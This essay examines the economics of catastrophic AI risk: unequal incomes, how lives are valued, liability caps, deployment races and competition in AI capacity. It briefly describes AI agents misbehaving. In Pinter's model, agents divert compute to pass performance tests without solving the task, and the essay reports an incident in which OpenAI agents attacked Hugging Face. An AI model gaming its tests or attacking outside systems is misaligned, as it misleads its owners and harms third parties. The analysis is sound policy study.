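The losses from cyberattacks can fall on people with very different incomes. If an attack takes money from a bank, insurers and shareholders may share the loss, and many of them are well off. But an attack that shuts down a hospital or a payment system may do the most harm to people who have no savings or no other hospital nearby. Insurance works badly when one flaw lets attackers into thousands of companies, because insurers then face all the claims at once.

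Compensation is least likely when the victims live in a different country from the developer. Equity weights therefore matter most for harm in poorer countries, where each lost dollar reduces wellbeing more and foreign taxpayers may pay nothing. The gains from early release can also be larger there. A planner has to compare these gains with the harm for each system, and can't assume that protecting poorer countries always means delaying release.

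*The Social Cost of Carbon with Intragenerational Inequality under Economic Uncertainty* (Van der Ploeg, Emmerling and Groom, 2022) finds that the planner should discount future damages less if growth increases inequality within a generation. The wealth expected from advanced AI is therefore a weaker reason to neglect future losses if most of it goes to a few owners.

Extinction has no concentration premium, since everyone dies and no one is left to pay or receive compensation. Inequality still affects the decision through who pays for prevention and how the planner values lives.

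### Valuing lives when incomes differ

Richer people will pay more for a small cut in their risk of death because they have more money, even if poorer people want to live just as much. If the value of a statistical life is proportional to income and is $10 million at the average American income, it is about $700,000 at the average African income. A planner who adds up these values would prefer saving one American to saving 14 Africans.

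In the version of Jones's utility function that values a year of life at six times a year's consumption today, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would pay about a fifth as much for a year of life, but losing that year would lower their wellbeing by five-sixths as much as it would lower the average American's. Equity weights correct for this gap by converting what people will pay into wellbeing.

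The function fails at lower incomes because it implies that life is no better than death at or below about $8,000 of consumption a year, and billions of people live on less. Its constant suits a rich country, and a planner shouldn't use it to value lives in a poor one.

Using one dollar value for everyone avoids this problem, and seems the better rule when rich countries or companies pay for the protection. It can harm the poor if they have to pay for the protection themselves. A country where people value reducing small risks to themselves at $700,000 per life saved would have to spend on AI safety as if the figure were $10 million, and could have less left for clean water or medicine that would save more lives.

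### Fair risks and large disasters

Even if every life counts equally, people may care how the risk of death is shared and whether many people could die at once. These concerns can conflict. Each arrangement below causes one death on average among 100 people:

| Arrangement | Each person's risk | Chance of at least two deaths | Most possible deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known person will die | 100% for one person, zero for the rest | 0% | 1 |
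| Everyone faces a separate risk | 1% | 26% | 100 |
| Everyone lives or dies together | 1% | 1% | 100 |

Consider three ways to distribute risk among 100 people, each with one expected death. In the first, one particular person is certain to die. In the second, each person independently has a 1% chance of dying. In the third, there is a 1% chance that all 100 die together. A planner who adds up expected wellbeing is indifferent between the three. One who especially wants to avoid large death tolls prefers the first, which is also the least fair because one person bears the entire risk. If this planner measures harm as the square of the number of deaths, the expected harm is 1 in the first arrangement, about 2 in the second and 100 in the third.

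Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich studied this conflict in 2017 for people whose risks are linked, as they would be if everyone used the same AI model. Fleurbaey and Zuber have worked on criteria for judging fairness by how people fare once the outcome is known. By these criteria, a shared fate has an advantage because no one ends up worse off than anyone else.

This argument is uncomfortable when the shared fate is death, and I think it should count for little in the case of extinction, which would also prevent every future life. Fairness is more useful for guiding smaller decisions. For example, a trial release to 1% of users protects the other 99% by exposing the 1% first. That seems acceptable if those users volunteer, know about the danger and are compensated for harm, but much less acceptable if the developer chooses a country for the trial because its regulator is weak.

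A lottery that exposed exactly one of the 100 people would be fair beforehand and would limit the death toll. So the conflict isn't inevitable, but developers and governments rarely control a risk that precisely.

### What the developer pays

A developer may bear only a small part of the harm its system causes. Under limited liability, a wider spread of possible damages can make the developer spend less on safety.

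Suppose a company can pay at most 2. If it is certain to cause damage of 1, it pays 1. If it instead has a 10% chance of causing damage of 10, the average damage is still 1, but the company expects to pay only 0.2, because it would pay 2 and others would bear the remaining 8. In the next table, spending x multiplies the probability of harm by e^(−10x), and both the planner and the company are risk neutral.

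| Damage without safety spending | Company's expected payment | Company spends | Planner spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for certain | 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 10% chance of 10 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 1% chance of 100 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.23 |

The planner's spending stays the same because average damage stays the same. A risk-averse planner who pays before the harm occurs would spend more as the spread of possible damages widened, so the gap between the two would grow even faster.

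Limited liability weakens the incentive to reduce the severity of accidents even more than the incentive to prevent them. Better monitoring that cut the damage from 10 to 5 would halve society's loss but save the company nothing, because it would owe 2 either way. Such a company may train its model to cause fewer accidents but neglect the tools for containing a large one.

Compulsory insurance can help by increasing the amount available to pay for damages. If it raised the cap to 10, the company would spend 0.23 in the second row, the same as the planner. But no insurer could cover the largest AI disasters. Guerreiro and colleagues' work on taxes also shows that an overoptimistic developer can spend too little even when it expects to pay in full. Rules that apply before release don't depend on collecting money afterwards.

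### Racing to release

Even a company that would suffer the full harm of a catastrophe may release its AI too early if a rival is about to cause the same catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models this as a race between two players to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work.

In a simple version, the first of two players to deploy has an 80% chance of winning a prize of 10 and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each player loses 100. A player that deploys expects 8 − 20 = −12. If it waits and its rival deploys, it expects −20. So it deploys, although both players would be better off at zero if neither did. If each player would lose 1,000 instead, the payoffs would be −192 and −200, and deploying would still be better by 8, because the expected loss from the catastrophe is the same whichever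 player deploys.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. A larger possible loss gives a planner a reason to hold back, but it doesn't change these players' decision to deploy.

The cancellation depends on the rival deploying anyway, with the same chance of catastrophe. If waiting lowered that chance from 20% to 15%, perhaps because the rival was more careful, a player would wait whenever the damage from a catastrophe exceeded 160. Tan contrasts his result with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides can cooperate before the race starts and a large enough danger makes restraint stable. The two models differ mostly on whether developers can still influence each other.

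The behaviour of AI companies supports both views. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when safety measures lagged behind capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued, which is close to Tan's reasoning. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, but OpenAI paused some work after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it later shelved a flagship model. Those delays lasted weeks, so they are weak evidence that a company would give up a decisive lead.

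Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make the developer liable for 2D, where D is the loss to each player, so that it bears the harm to both. The other is to share the prize. In the simple version, if the two players split the prize of 10 equally regardless of who deploys first, neither gains by going first.

Liability of that size again exceeds the cap, because a company can't pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and no court would exist after extinction. Tan accepts that enforcement is a problem but argues that liability would still deter developers, because they can't tell in advance whether a misaligned system would cause a small disaster or a fatal one. This is plausible if the same safety work prevents both, but it doesn't help against a danger whose only likely outcome is too large for anyone to pay for. Prize-sharing avoids that difficulty, but the leading company or country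 would have to agree to it while it still expected to win.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, studies a less extreme race. Two companies improve their models over time, and the first to release gets a larger share of the market. After t years of development, a model's quality is 1 − e^(−t) and its harm is e^(−2t), so waiting makes it both better and safer. The next table shows the solution to this example for a 10% discount rate and equal weight on harm and customer value.

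| Who decides | First release | Harm, compared with immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2.6 years | 0.5% |
| One company without a rival | 2.4 years | 0.8% |
| Two companies, first gets 60% of the market | 0.7 years | 24% |
| Two companies, first gets 80% of the market | 0.2 years | 67% |

In this example, competition causes nearly all the harm. Without rivals, even a company that ignores safety completely waits almost as long as the planner to deploy, because customers want the better model. Qi concludes that more competition among AI developers can reduce welfare, whereas antitrust policy usually aims to promote competition.

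That conclusion depends on quality and safety rising together. More development can also make an AI system more capable of hacking or deception, and a monopolist would then have no commercial reason to wait until the system was safe. The economic model is therefore more convincing about ordinary defects than about dangerous capabilities.

Qi finds that a minimum safety standard can achieve the best release date, while a compulsory waiting period makes things worse. Qi argues that companies stop improving a model when they submit it, so under a waiting period they submit earlier to keep their place in the race. This doesn't seem to follow from the paper's payoffs. A delay that applies to every company reduces the value of being first and of being second by the same proportion, so companies should submit when they would otherwise have released, and the same model should come out later. A waiting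 period would then do little for safety unless developers used it for safety work. A standard is better if regulators can measure safety, which is hard.

### Investors and shared risk

Competition also affects how much AI capacity companies build. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pinter (2026) studies companies that hand computing capacity to AI agents. An agent can use the capacity for the work its owner wants or divert some of it, for example to pass a performance test without solving the underlying problem. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the higher the probability q of a loss that hits every company.

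If a fraction ρ of income survives the loss, companies expect to keep the share

m = 1 − q + ρq

of their income. An agent diverts capacity until m times the profit from another unit of useful work equals the gain in its test score. When diversion rises, useful AI work becomes scarcer and more profitable at the margin, which discourages further diversion. But a higher q lowers m and leaves the test score unchanged, so the danger of a common loss makes diversion more attractive. The economy can therefore settle at either low or high diversion.

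Each investor considers its own exposure to the common loss but takes the probability of that loss as given. If 100 equal companies share the loss, a company that spends $1 million on control to prevent $5 million of expected losses gets only $50,000 of the benefit. In Pinter's one-sector model, companies may build too much AI capacity for the same reason, and a small coordinated cut can make people better off. The result can reverse with two sectors, because expanding AI in one sector can raise prices in the other and draw the other sector's agents back to useful work.

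Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers imply little diversion and little extra danger from the common loss. But those answers are guesses, and the adverse scenarios imply much greater losses.

In the model, people aren't necessarily better off if all companies spend more on verifying their agents but keep the same AI capacity. Wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly offsets the fall in diversion. A small coordinated shift of money from capacity to verification can do better, because it reduces diversion and the common risk without reducing useful production. A regulator who requires more safety spending may therefore also need to limit how much capacity companies build.
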